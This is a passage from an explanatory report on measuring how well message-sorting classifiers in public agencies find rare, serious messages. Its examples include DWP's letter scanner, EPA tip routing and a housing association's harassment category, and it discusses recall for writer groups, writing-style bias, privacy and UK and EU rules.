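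The alternative is to state how bad each error is and choose a threshold accordingly. Majumder and colleagues did this for the model that discards irrelevant tips. They first chose the threshold with the highest F1, then worked out the best one if losing a relevant tip were 20 times as costly as reading an irrelevant one:

| | Threshold for best F1 | Threshold for 20-to-1 costs |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant tips discarded per year | 101 | 8 |
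| Irrelevant tips that officers read per year | 321 | 632 |
| Total cost (one irrelevant tip read = 1) | 2,341 | 792 |

The F1 threshold discards 93 more relevant tips than the other threshold and saves officers from reading 311 irrelevant ones, so it is better only if losing a relevant tip is less than about 3.3 times as bad as reading an irrelevant one. The figure of 20 was only an illustration, but anyone who disagrees with it can suggest another, whereas a developer who uses F1 chooses a trade-off without stating it.

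Macro-F1 is therefore useful for detecting neglected categories when nobody has yet worked out which messages are serious. Calling it a fairness measure overstates what it measures, because it doesn't account for people or consequences.

### The Whitemail scanner

DWP's letter scanner looks for rare, serious messages, such as those that mention suicide or domestic abuse. The scanner can read handwritten letters as well as typed ones, according to the official record DWP published in November 2025.

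The scanner uses a version of BART, a language model from Facebook, built to predict whether one sentence follows from another. The software turns each theme into a statement, such as "this letter is about domestic abuse", and BART estimates how likely the letter is to imply it. The model doesn't learn the themes from past letters, so a shortage of letters about domestic abuse can't bias it as it would bias a classifier trained on those letters. The results depend instead on how developers word each theme and where they set the thresholds.

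They settled both mainly with synthetic documents, at least 15 per theme. DWP says that the model performed "without failure" on the test data and that it measured precision, recall and F1, but DWP has published no scores.

Even if the model found all 15 documents for a theme, the 95% interval for its recall would extend down to 0.80. If 1% of the 25,000 daily letters showed signs of vulnerability, a recall of 0.80 would mean missing 50 people a day. Recall on real letters could be even lower, because the developers adjusted the scanner on these same documents and real letters are messier than synthetic ones. The team that leads DWP's work on vulnerable claimants supplied the samples for the synthetic letters, which should have made them more realistic. But someone in crisis may write two pages about a late payment and mention only in the last line that they can't go on.

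DWP describes two main safeguards. Staff review the daily list of flagged letters and can open the scanned original before deciding whether to step in. The department also kept its existing casework alongside the scanner, which plays no part in deciding who receives benefits.

The staff review can catch false alarms but not misses, because a missed letter isn't on the list. After launch, staff adjusted the thresholds, which improved precision. Raising a threshold usually lowers recall, but DWP doesn't say whether recall fell here.

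If the scanner misses someone's letter, only ordinary casework protects them. If that casework is as careful as it was before the scanner, they are no worse off, and the people the scanner does find are better off. This is a strong argument for using the scanner even if its recall is mediocre. The argument would be weaker if staff came to assume that unflagged letters are safe. DWP lists less manual sorting among the scanner's benefits, so fewer people may now look at unflagged letters early on. DWP hasn't published evidence on whether either of these is happening.

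Flagged letters could also be mishandled. DWP says in one part of its record that only letters without signs of vulnerability get an everyday theme such as "change of address", but in another part it says every letter gets one. If the first description is correct, a suicidal claimant who also gives a new address depends on the person reading the letter to notice both. This matters, given the nine reviews that involved a change of address.

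Claimants can't easily spot any of these failures. The Independent reported that DWP doesn't tell them about the scanner, and that its internal data protection assessment concluded they "do not need to know". Someone who doesn't know that software read their letter can't complain that it missed something. MPs haven't learned much more. In October 2026, one asked whether reviews of how DWP handles post had found room for improvement. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), was that central units open, scan and index letters and that DWP keeps the process under continual review. It gave no findings and didn't mention the software that reads the letters.

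### Compared with what?

A misfiled message harms someone only if it would have been handled better without the classifier, and the usual alternative also makes mistakes. In Beskorovainyi's study, operators working alone assigned the right type to 67% of appeals, while the classifier the agency later adopted got 78% right.

That comparison covers only three types of appeal, each making up at least a quarter of the data, so it can't show who is better at recognising rare subjects. Beskorovainyi also led development of the commercial product that includes the classifier.

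In practice, the agency's software suggests a type and an operator confirms or corrects it. Beskorovainyi didn't measure how accurate the two are together, which is what matters to citizens. In a later audit, operators judged more than 95% of the system's labels correct, but they could see each label before judging it, and the model had by then trained on labels that operators had approved. Operators get a third of appeals wrong unaided, so they may not notice when the software is wrong.

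The EPA's existing routing is an even weaker standard because it is a simple rule rather than human judgment. It uses only the boxes the sender ticked, not the text of the tip, and sends any tip marked as intentional to the Criminal Division. It can't discard anything, so it gets every irrelevant tip wrong. Its accuracy was 31.8%, against 82.4% for the two language models.

The averages in this table come from the precision and recall that Majumder and colleagues report for each category:

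| | Tips per year | Existing rule | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, irrelevant | 1,645 | 0% | 80.5% |
| Recall, civil | 2,592 | 26.1% | 84.9% |
| Recall, criminal | 1,006 | 98.5% | 79.2% |
| Accuracy | | 31.8% | 82.4% |
| Macro recall | | 41.5% | 81.5% |
| Macro-F1 | | 0.25 | 0.81 |

Accuracy, macro recall and macro-F1 all improve greatly, but recall for criminal tips, the smallest and most serious category, falls by 19 points. Even the F1 score for criminal tips rises, from 0.37 to 0.75, because precision more than triples. Only the criminal recall row shows that more people who report a crime would have their tip sent to the wrong place.

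It is less clear whether those people would be worse off. The existing rule finds nearly all criminal tips because it sends 84% of all tips to the Criminal Division. Officers there must read about 4,400 tips a year to find fewer than 1,000 that belong to them, so a correctly routed tip may wait a long time. With the language models, the division would receive about 1,100 tips. Most criminal tips might then be read sooner, but the 200 that went to the Civil Division first might be read later. Majumder and colleagues had no data on processing times and tested the system only on past tips, so they couldn't tell which effect is larger.

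The EPA could avoid this trade-off by lowering the threshold for criminal tips. The models could then match the rule's recall of 98.5%, with a precision of 41.7% instead of the rule's 22.5%. The Criminal Division would receive about 2,400 tips a year, twice as many as with the F1 threshold but little more than half of what its officers read now.

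## Who is missed within a rare category?

Lowering a threshold raises a category's recall, but recall doesn't show whose messages the classifier finds, because it averages over every writer and every kind of message in the category. Suppose the housing association gathers 100 harassment messages and its classifier finds 64. Tenants who grew up speaking English wrote 80 of the 100, and the classifier found 60 of those. Tenants who learned English as adults wrote the other 20, and it found four. The association's table would show a recall of 0.64, although recall is 0.75 for the first group and 0.20 for the second.

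### Cells and fairness criteria

The 20 messages from tenants who learned English as adults form a category-group cell, which is the set of messages in one category written by one group of people. Several definitions of fairness compare groups this way, but they differ in what they require to be equal.

Demographic parity requires the classifier to put the same share of each group's messages in the category. This is a poor criterion for harassment, because even a perfect classifier would violate it if one group suffered more harassment. Equal opportunity requires equal recall, meaning the classifier is equally likely to recognise a harassment message from any group. Equalised odds also requires equal false-alarm rates.

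A classifier with a recall of 0.20 for both groups would satisfy equal opportunity, so a developer could meet the criterion by making the classifier worse for fluent writers. Doing so wouldn't improve the worst-group miss rate, which is the highest miss rate of any group, here 0.80. That rate falls only if the classifier finds more messages from the group it serves worst. But a classifier that flags everything has a worst-group miss rate of zero, so evaluators also need to report the number of false alarms.

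### Kinds of message within one category

Harassment also covers different problems, such as threats from a neighbour, racist graffiti and a member of staff who keeps visiting. If most harassment messages are about neighbours, the category's recall will mostly depend on how well the classifier recognises those messages.

Bellinger, Corizzo and Japkowicz (2023), in *Performance Estimation bias in Class Imbalance with Minority Subconcepts*, argue that even scores designed for imbalanced data can hide which examples within a rare category are missed. They took 16 sets of numerical data (not text) and merged the categories in each into one common category and one rare one, so they knew which original category, or sub-type, every rare example came from. They also thinned the rare category so that each sub-type was half the size of the one before.

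They then trained classifiers and scored them on all the test data, and again on the common examples plus a single sub-type. The table shows the correlation across the 16 datasets between the overall score and the scores for the largest and smallest sub-types, with 1 being a perfect correlation. In the weighted versions, every sub-type counts equally.

| Score | Largest sub-type | Smallest sub-type | Largest, weighted | Smallest, weighted |
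|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Macro recall | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| F1 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.64 |

The overall scores correlate strongly with scores on the largest sub-type and much more weakly with scores on the smallest. Some of the difference is probably noise, which lowers correlations. One dataset had only three rare examples and another had 15 spread over eight sub-types, so chance largely determined some of the scores for the smallest sub-types.

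Standard remedies for imbalance made the problem worse for AUC and macro recall. For AUC, the gap between the two correlations grew from about 0.44 to 0.70. Bellinger and colleagues suspect that the remedies reinforce the imbalance inside the rare category. Copying messages would do this, because making 234 copies of every harassment message keeps the ratio of neighbour complaints to staff complaints the same.

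Classifiers didn't always do worse on small sub-types. In a few datasets the smallest sub-type was among the easiest to recognise because it looked unlike anything in the common category, as farmers' complaints were in Central Java. Weighting also requires someone to know the sub-types. The association's staff could mark them while reading the harassment messages.

### A chest X-ray study as a model of method

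In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tracked misses for individual combinations of category and group. They studied software that looks for diseases in chest X-rays, so their numbers don't apply to messages, but an office could use the same method.

The researchers built the software in six steps and measured who it missed at each one. The main test used VinDr, a collection with 1,500 test images and 15 labels, five of them rare. The ranking score in the table is higher when the software scores true cases above the rest, and it doesn't involve a threshold.

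| Step | What changed | Ranking score | Miss rate, rare findings | Worst miss rate by sex | Worst miss rate by age group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training | 0.611 | 0.665 | 0.705 | 0.822 |
| 2 | Asymmetric loss (easy "no" answers count less) | 0.616 | 0.551 | 0.557 | 0.549 |
| 3 | Step 2 plus heavier weights for rare findings | 0.588 | 0.614 | 0.613 | 0.756 |
| 4 | Training aimed at the group of patients with the worst results | 0.648 | 0.540 | 0.616 | 0.554 |
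| 5 | Step 2 plus heavier weights for small category-group cells | 0.635 | 0.471 | 0.507 | 0.633 |
| 6 | Step 5 with new thresholds for rare findings | 0.635 | 0.269 | 0.157 | 0.133 |

Step 5 missed fewer rare findings than step 2, but its worst age group fared worse (0.633 against 0.549). With so few patients, this difference could be chance, but an average over all patients would not have shown it.

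Steps 1 to 5 used the thresholds with the highest F1 on validation images. For step 6, Pham and colleagues kept the software from step 5 and changed only the thresholds for the five rare findings. They chose thresholds that gave the worst-off group the highest recall while keeping precision at 5% or more. The miss rate fell from 0.471 to 0.269, and the ranking score stayed the same because the underlying scores did not change.

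The improvement came with many more false alarms, and flags for rare findings rose from 4.9 to 38.9 per 100 studies. A precision floor of 10% gave 18.2 flags per 100 studies and a miss rate of 0.313. That kept more than three-quarters of the improvement with about 40% of the extra flags. Pham and colleagues treat the choice of floor as a clinical policy decision.

The five rare findings had between 3 and 19 positive cases each, 56 in total. The published figures imply that 0.269 is the plain average of five miss rates: 3 of 19, 0 of 16, 1 of 11, 3 of 7 and 2 of 3. Detecting one more case of the rarest finding would lower this average by 0.067, compared with 0.011 for the most common of the five. The software missed nine of the 56 cases, compared with 38 at step 1. It raised about 580 flags to find the other 47, so roughly one flag in 12 was correct.

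Only 49% of the test images had a usable record of the patient's sex, and only 31% had a recorded age. If the rare cases were typical, about 27 of the 56 had a known sex and 17 a known age, divided among five findings and several groups. These gaps probably explain why the worst-group miss rates at step 6 are lower than the overall miss rate, which is impossible if both cover the same patients and average them in the same way. Patients with no recorded sex or age may have been missed more often, or findings with no cases in a group may have dropped out of that group's average.

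A second collection, MIMIC, had 78,946 test images and 2,889 rare positive cases, and its records included race and insurance. The new thresholds cut the miss rate only from 0.866 to 0.741, while flags tripled from 6.4 to 19.3 per 100 studies. The worst miss rate for any racial group fell from 0.945 to 0.880. Changing a threshold can only catch cases that the software already scores fairly high, and the ranking score for rare findings was 0.067 on MIMIC, compared with 0.558 on VinDr.

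The method would help a public office because the software doesn't need to know a person's group when it handles a new case. Each finding has a single threshold for all patients, so developers need to know people's groups only while they train the software and choose its thresholds.

### Does writing style change the result?

For text, most of the evidence is about a narrower question: whether the same message gets a different result when someone words it differently.

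The study closest to complaint handling is *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026). Priest had two language models rewrite 1,000 complaints from the CFPB's database in 36 styles each. The styles varied the writer's apparent age, education, social status and location, and the models were told to preserve every fact. Three AI systems then decided whether each complaint deserved money, some other remedy or nothing.

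The models awarded money slightly more often to complaints written in older, college-educated or higher-status styles. The largest gap between groups was 0.47 percentage points, between college and high-school styles for GPT-4o-mini, which awarded money to 8.6% of the texts.

Individual decisions were much less stable. GPT-4o-mini made different decisions about money for two versions of the same complaint 3.8% of the time, and GPT-5-mini did so 6.3% of the time. These rates are low mainly because most complaints get no money in any style. If one version of a complaint wins money from GPT-4o-mini, the chance that another version doesn't is about 22% (half of 3.8%, divided by the 8.6% of texts that were awarded money). For GPT-5-mini, which awarded money to 11.4% of the texts, the chance is about 28%. A low overall rate of disagreement can therefore hide frequent disagreement about a rare outcome,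 just as accuracy hides failures in a rare category.

Most of this instability had little to do with the social group that a style was meant to represent. For the third system, Jev, which returns probabilities, consistent effects of these styles accounted for about 1.6% of the variation between versions of a complaint. Other differences in wording and the choice of rewriting model accounted for most of the rest. Some rewrites also altered facts. Two other language models checked a sample of rewrites and flagged material changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of them. Leaving out the flagged versions reduced disagreement in GPT-4o-mini's decisions only from 5.0% to 4.7%.

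Priest's results probably understate what some real writers experience. The styles are a language model's stereotypes of how groups write, and Priest didn't test dialects or English as a second language. The complaints had also already passed through language detection and a length filter. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) describes language-detection tools that wrongly labelled African Americans' tweets as non-English more often than white people's. Current tools may be better, but any such filter can remove the people an audit most needs to include. In a live system, the filter could drop their messages before the classifier sees them.

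Medical triage shows larger effects. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the gender or tone of patient descriptions, for example by making them more emotional or hesitant. They asked doctors and five language models whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit or needed tests. Where the doctors' majority advice stayed the same, accuracy fell by 1.3 to 14.2 points across the models. GPT-4o matched the doctors on the original texts, with about 92% accuracy, but lost 10 points when the tone became more colourful. These models were already old in 2026, and newer ones may be less sensitive to such changes.

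Studies of dialect mostly use exam questions rather than letters. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took questions that a model had answered correctly in standard American English and asked them again in other varieties. On a broad knowledge test, GPT-4o-mini got 7.3% of them wrong in Southern English and 2.6% wrong in Chicano English. Because the model had originally got all of these questions right, any rewording would have produced some errors. *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020) gives an example closer to sorting messages, in which software for detecting toxic posts rated tweets with features of African-American English as more offensive. A housing association using such a filter might misclassify a tenant's report of abuse as an abusive message.

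Spelling matters most for simple classifiers. Amsterdam's software scores individual words, so it can't use a misspelling of "rubbish" that never appeared in the training data. This affects short messages more, because there are fewer other words to classify them by.

Speech and handwriting add another source of error, since a classifier only sees the transcript. *TRIDENT* (2025), a design for emergency call centres in the Caribbean, observes that callers under acute stress shift towards creole, which speech recognition transcribes least accurately. Transcription would then be least reliable for the most urgent calls. Similarly, a shaky hand could make handwritten letters harder for DWP's scanner to read accurately.

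### Tests on real groups of writers

Two UK government evaluations compared real groups, and neither found a meaningful gap. Both tested tools that assign themes to answers in public consultations.

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) used 3,612 answers from about 1,200 people, with themes assigned by human annotators as the reference labels. It compared average F1 per answer by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and language. F1 was 0.01 lower for people whose main language wasn't English, with a standard error of 0.02, so a gap of up to about 0.05 is possible.

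This test could not have detected a failure limited to one theme and one group of people. Suppose a theme occurs in 2% of answers and the tool misses it whenever a second-language speaker raises it. The average F1 for second-language speakers would fall by at most 0.02, which is no larger than the standard error. The evaluation included 129 second-language speakers, so only two or three of them would have raised the theme in answer to any one question.

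The participants also came from a paid online panel, which requires some fluency and comfort with computers. Only 11 were 70 or over and only seven had no formal qualifications, so both groups were too small to analyse. The department warns that the annotators may have been biased. If they misread second-language writers in the same way as the tool, their labels would match its errors and make it look accurate.

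The other evaluation had real respondents and a far larger sample. In the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), civil servants checked the themes that a tool had assigned to 70,738 answers in DWP's consultation on disability benefits. Mean F1 was 0.819 for people who said they had a disability or health condition and 0.815 for those who said they didn't, which is good evidence that the tool did about equally well for the two groups overall. But the first group includes people with back pain, people with learning disabilities and people who dictate their answers, and its score is an average over all of them and over all themes.

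Longer answers needed more correction. Answers that reviewers checked in under five seconds averaged 14 words and 0.40 changes, while those that took over a minute averaged 70 words and 0.72 changes. Making changes takes time, so this comparison exaggerates the effect of length. Still, reviewers added almost three times as many themes as they removed, so people who raised several problems in one answer may have been more likely to have one overlooked.

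Less reassuringly, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) found in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* that when language models labelled interviews with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, their errors varied with the characteristics of the person interviewed. Simpler classifiers trained on careful human labels had less error and bias. The language models date from 2023, but the interview transcripts are further from a typical model's training data than a British consultation is.

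### When nobody knows who wrote the messages

Most offices don't record a writer's first language, education or ethnicity, so they can't calculate recall for a cell. They have several partial substitutes.

The simplest approach is to divide messages by features of the text, such as length, spelling errors, or whether the original was handwritten or translated. The association can calculate recall for short and long harassment messages without asking anyone for personal information. Text features don't identify groups of people, but they can show which kinds of writing the classifier misses most often, and a developer can often fix that directly.

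Rewriting messages, as in Priest's study, also needs no group data. The association could rewrite each of its five harassment messages in several styles, check that the facts stayed the same, and see whether the label changes. Thirty-six styles would give 180 texts, but they would still cover only five cases. The test can show whether style affects the label in those cases, but it can't estimate how often real tenants' messages are missed because of their style.

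Rewriting can also help. Rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision cut GPT-4o-mini's education and social-status gaps by 94% and 87%, but it reversed two of Jev's gaps and didn't make individual decisions noticeably more stable. It also made complaints less emotional, and Priest warns that this could erase signs of distress. A scanner for suicidal claimants should therefore run on the original letter.

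Researchers often use data about a writer's area in place of data about the writer. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) matched 687,241 CFPB complaints to local education levels by postal code, and *Scaling the Queue* (2026) joined New York City complaints to census data on income, ethnicity and language.

Comparing miss rates by district can understate the gaps between groups of people. Suppose a classifier misses 60% of harassment messages from second-language speakers and 20% from everyone else. If second-language speakers write 30% of the messages in one district and 10% in another, the districts' miss rates are 32% and 24%. The districts differ by only eight points, although the two groups differ by 40. *Scaling the Queue* also notes that complaints from underserved areas have fewer recorded outcomes, so reference labels based on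 outcomes would be scarcest where an office most needs them.

Guessing a writer's group from the text is a worse option. Half of Priest's rewrites imitated an older writer, yet GPT-4o-mini labelled 96% of them as written by someone young. An office that relied on such guesses would also infer sensitive facts that tenants had chosen not to share.

### The privacy cost of asking

The association could ask tenants a voluntary question, which would give better information than a postcode, but some people won't answer, and they may differ from those who do. In the disability benefits consultation, reviewers found that 5.8% of answers from people who preferred not to give their disability status fitted none of the listed themes, compared with 4.4% for the other two groups.

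The cells that matter most also carry the greatest privacy risk. If one of the five harassment messages came from a deaf tenant, a table showing "deaf tenants: 0 of 1 found" would reveal to neighbours and staff that this tenant had reported harassment. When the complaint is about a member of staff, the landlord holding the data is also a party to the dispute. Removing names doesn't solve this. According to Priest, the CFPB says that removing personal details from the complaints it publishes reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk of identifying someone.

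The association can lower the risk by asking only the people whose messages are in the test set, keeping their answers apart from the case files, and deleting the answers after the test. It can also publish results only for cells above a minimum size. This rule protects the deaf tenant but keeps the smallest cells out of the public table, so someone inside the association has to read those messages one by one.

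## What would a fairness evaluation need besides performance scores?

The housing association could know its classifier's recall for every category and every group of tenants without knowing whether a tenant whose message was misrouted ever got help. Finding out takes six steps, mostly asking people and keeping records.

### 1. Rank the messages by severity and urgency

Severity is how much a person loses if nobody ever acts on their message. Urgency is how soon waiting starts to hurt them. For the association, a first attempt might look like this:

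| Message | Category | If nobody ever acts | Waiting does harm within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell of gas | Repairs | Possible death | Minutes |
| Threats from a neighbour | Harassment | Possible injury | Hours or days |
| Can't pay this month | Rent | Possible loss of the home | Weeks |
| Dripping tap | Repairs | A higher water bill | Months |

Repairs appears at both ends of the ranking, so a single rank for the category would be useless. Staff can mark the dangerous repairs in the test set and calculate recall for them separately, without changing the association's category list.

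Caseworkers should help with the ranking because they see how cases end, and people who write in should help because they know about losses that are never recorded. *Scaling the Queue* describes software for choosing what New York's buildings department should do about a complaint, such as inspect now or defer. The researchers consulted intake staff, who explained which actions differ in practice, and tenant groups in the South Bronx and Central Brooklyn. The tenant groups were frustrated that the city acknowledged complaints without any visible follow-up, which intake staff might not have thought to mention. Partly because of these conversations, the researchers made keeping homes in use an explicit goal of the software.

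Some people won't come to such a meeting. A tenant being harassed by a member of staff is unlikely to discuss it with the landlord in the room, so the association would need an independent group, such as an advice charity, to ask.

### 2. Put a cost on a miss

In the earlier comparison of two systems for urgent messages, system A missed one and raised 50 false alarms, while system B missed eight and raised none. If a miss is c times as bad as a false alarm, the total harm from errors is c + 50 for A and 8c for B. A is therefore better when c is greater than 50/7, or about 7.1.

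The association only needs to know whether c is above or below 7.1. If a false alarm wastes two minutes of a caseworker's time, A is better as long as missing an urgent message is worse than wasting about 14 minutes. Hardly anyone would dispute this when the message is a threat of violence.

The boiler test in *Scaling the Queue* has the same structure with real records. The researchers trained two systems to decide which boilers to inspect and tested them on 167,379 records, of which about 8% had a defect:

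| | REINFORCE | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Missed defects | 729 | 169 |
| Unnecessary inspections | 41,407 | 46,438 |
| F1 | 0.371 | 0.358 |
| Total cost if a miss equals 26 unnecessary inspections | 60,361 | 50,832 |

DQN finds 560 more defects than the other system but causes 5,031 more unnecessary inspections, or about nine for each extra defect. The researchers judged a miss to be 26 times as bad as an unnecessary inspection, so DQN is clearly better by their own standard. Yet the other system has a higher F1, even though it misses four times as many defects. Anyone who considers a miss more than about nine times as bad as an unnecessary inspection would also choose DQN.

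Some caseworkers will refuse to put a number on how bad it is to miss a letter about suicide. The office can instead ask how many ordinary letters they would be willing to read to find one more such letter. Their answer gives the same information in terms of work they know.

### 3. Follow messages through the office

A misfiled message harms its writer only if nobody corrects the mistake in time. The association can record, for a sample of messages, when each one arrived, when someone able to deal with it opened it, and what that person did. Suppose the repairs team forwards one of the three misfiled harassment messages the same day and another after nine days. It mends the broken lock mentioned in the third and closes the message without forwarding it. The classifier's recall is still 0.40, but four of the five messages reached the right person, one of them nine days late.

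None of the mail sorters described so far comes with published figures of this kind. *Scaling the Queue* doesn't provide them either, because the researchers tested the software on past records and the city never used it. The results show which defects the software would have flagged, but not what would have happened to residents.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a classifier to flag possible fraud in requests for an advance, which is money that people can ask for before their first benefit payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering April 2024 to March 2025, reports that people whom the classifier flagged and staff then approved had a median wait one day longer than people whose requests went through automatically.

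This has a real effect on citizens, but the median doesn't show all of it. The median would still be one day if a tenth of the flagged people had waited a month. It also leaves out anyone staff wrongly turned down, although those people can apply again.

### Do reviewers catch the errors?

Having a person make the final decision is a weaker safeguard if that person tends to accept whatever the computer suggests, which is known as automation bias. Offices often cite this human review to defend a classifier. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an earlier DWP analysis, from February 2024, of the same fraud classifier. The analysis relied on a human always making the decision, but didn't mention automation bias. DWP didn't respond when the magazine asked whether it had assessed automation bias.

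According to the 2025 assessment, DWP doesn't tell staff that a request came from the classifier, and it mixes randomly chosen requests in with the flagged ones. The classifier's referrals were about three times as effective at identifying fraud as the random ones. Because staff didn't know which were which, deference to the software probably doesn't explain the difference.

The first precaution is hard to apply to mail-sorting software, because the label determines whose queue a message goes into. A repairs officer who opens a harassment message already knows that the software labelled it a repair.

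In Beskorovainyi's later audit, operators approved nearly all the labels the software showed them. That is consistent with automation bias but doesn't prove it, because the model may have improved.

The association could measure the effect directly with old messages from closed cases. Suppose staff label 40 messages with no suggestion and another 40 with a wrong suggestion from the software. If they choose the software's wrong category for 4 of the first 40 and 16 of the second, the suggestions have raised their error rate from 10% to 40%.

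The result also gives a better estimate of how many messages remain misfiled after staff corrections. If staff correct 60% of wrong labels, a classifier that misses 60% of harassment messages leaves 0.60 × 0.40, or 24%, of them in the wrong place. This assumes that staff notice a misfiled harassment message as readily as any other, which they may not if the tenant mentions the harassment only in the last line.

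### 4. Read what the classifier didn't flag

As with DWP's letter scanner, reviewers who see only flagged messages can't find the ones the classifier missed, so someone has to read a random sample of the unflagged messages.

Without this step, errors also get into the next version of the classifier. Software trained on New York's inspection records may treat areas with few recorded defects as safe, even if inspectors rarely went there. *Scaling the Queue* proposes giving a random sample of low-priority complaints the high-priority treatment, so that the records include some cases the software would have ignored.

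The same can happen with letters. Suppose tenants send 100 harassment messages, the classifier finds 40 and staff correct another 20. The other 40 stay filed as repairs. If the association retrains the classifier on its files, two-fifths of the harassment messages will be labelled as repairs in the training data. The classifier's score could even improve, because a test set from the same files would count these mistakes as correct.

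### 5. Check the categories, and let people dispute a label

The steps so far take the category list for granted. Researchers call a measure valid if it measures what its users think it does. A manager who sees "harassment: 5" in a report may think five tenants were harassed, but 5 is only the number of messages that a person or program labeled as harassment.

Reference labels can also be less accurate for some groups than for others. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions counts a fraud flag as correct if staff then refuse the payment, so an honest claimant who couldn't produce the right documents might count as a correct flag. If this happened more often in one group, the flags would look more accurate for that group than they are.

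The association can test its list with little effort. Two caseworkers can label the same 50 messages separately, using only the category names, and then discuss where their labels differ. Someone can also read everything under "other" and look for a subject that should have its own category.

The writers can also help, if they know how the office has labelled their message. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the transparency record for the fraud classifier, notes that people can appeal against payment decisions in the usual way and that there is no separate process for the classifier. That works for a refusal, but a tenant can't appeal against having a message filed under repairs, and may never learn that it happened.

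An automatic reply could fix this by naming the category and asking the tenant to write back if it is wrong. But some labels should never appear in such a reply. For example, an abuser could open a letter home that mentions domestic abuse. Even if a category gets few corrections, the classifier may still handle it badly, since people who seldom complain will probably seldom correct a label either.

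### 6. Repeat after every change

A new model, a new threshold, a revised category list or a supplier's update can all change who gets missed. Even if the software stays the same, the messages change. *Scaling the Queue* reports that its complaint-triage classifiers failed on held-out records from 2020, and advises against using them without a trial under live conditions.

They also suggest deciding in advance when to switch a system off. The city would suspend it if the gap between groups grew by more than a set margin, if it found fewer defects than the existing method over 60 days, or if staff reported too much friction.

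A 60-day rule like this is little use for a rare category. The association receives about five harassment messages a year, so an average 60-day period contains fewer than one. It would do better to keep a fixed set of old messages, including every harassment message it can find, and run each new version on them. Staff would then need to read only the messages whose label had changed. The set must stay out of the training data, and it needs new messages from time to time because tenants' language changes.

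According to its transparency record, DWP retrains its fraud classifier if performance falls significantly or a fairness assessment finds disparities. Retraining could create a new disparity while removing the old one, so DWP has also said it will repeat the analysis afterwards.

### What UK rules require

UK central government bodies must publish a record of certain algorithmic tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. It includes triage tools and tools that process complaints or consultation responses, so a department's mail sorter can be covered even if it doesn't decide who is entitled to anything. Handwriting recognition software is also covered if misreading some people's writing could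 affect their applications.

Several email classifiers already have records. The Foreign Office's *Correspondence Triage* describes software that classifies every email sent to the department's correspondence address. The Information Commissioner's Office's *Registration Inbox AI* describes a naive Bayes classifier that replaced manual sorting by staff.

According to *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), departments must publish a record or show how they plan to, but failing to do so doesn't automatically block their spending. The requirement doesn't cover local councils or housing associations.

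A record can also describe a tool without evaluating it. In its record for a fraud classifier, DWP withheld 17 fields, including the amount of training data and how representative it was. The record's only measure of accuracy is that the classifier is about three times as effective as random selection.

Under the public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010, public bodies must consider how their work affects people with any of the nine protected characteristics, which include age, disability and race. The duty applies whether a person or a computer sorts the post.

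DWP's fairness assessment is an example of an equality analysis. For each group, DWP calculated how often the classifier flagged people and how often staff agreed with the flag, then divided both figures by those of a comparison group. It treated ratios below 0.80 or above 1.25 as notable. The classifier flagged people who weren't UK nationals more often than the comparison group, but staff agreed with those flags no more often, so it may have been flagging that group too often. For some age groups, staff agreed with the flags less often than for the comparison group, and DWP decided to retrain the classifier.

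The Independent Monitoring Authority, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, later examined the classifier. IMA (2026) reports that DWP showed it evidence, some of it classified, that nationality isn't among the risk factors. This doesn't contradict DWP's finding, because other details of a claim can correlate with nationality. Excluding a characteristic from the inputs therefore doesn't guarantee equal results.

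Age was the only protected characteristic that DWP could check. The department requires answers from at least 70% of people before it analyses a characteristic, and too few flagged claimants had answered the optional equality questions. A mail sorter would usually have even less information about the people whose mail it sorts.

Equality analysis compares groups of people, not categories of message, so it would not flag a classifier that missed most harassment messages from every group at similar rates.

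### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, many of which it lists in Annex III. A 2026 amendment postponed these requirements, which will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

Most software that only sorts mail will probably escape them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives examples of where the line falls:

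| What the software does | Status under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Names the office that should assess a benefit application | Not on the list |
| Sorts school applications by the grade applied for | Exempt, as a "narrow procedural task" |
| Assesses applications for unemployment support and ranks them | High-risk |
| Flags benefit applications for a fraud check | High-risk |
| Classifies emergency calls by urgency | High-risk |
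| Judges the urgency of chats with an emergency mental health service | High-risk |

The exemption doesn't cover software that scores or ranks material, or that profiles people. Having a person check the results doesn't by itself take a system off the list.

The association's sorter most resembles the first example. A scanner that looks for signs of danger in ordinary letters, as DWP's does, is harder to classify. It scores letters, so it probably couldn't use the exemption for narrow procedural tasks. But it would need the exemption only if it were on the high-risk list, and the closest entries there concern eligibility for benefits and emergency services. An EU agency could therefore run a scanner for letters about suicide outside the high-risk rules.

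The draft guidelines classify a system by its intended purpose, not by the consequences of its mistakes. The Act lists sorting documents into categories as an example of a limited risk. DWP's nine reviews of serious cases in which staff hadn't acted on a change of address suggest that routine sorting isn't always harmless.

### What can a small agency afford?

All of this takes staff time, and a small agency may have nobody who can analyse data. The UK's transparency policy leaves out many very small public bodies to avoid burdening them disproportionately. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues more broadly that the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that the 2026 amendment only allowed more time.

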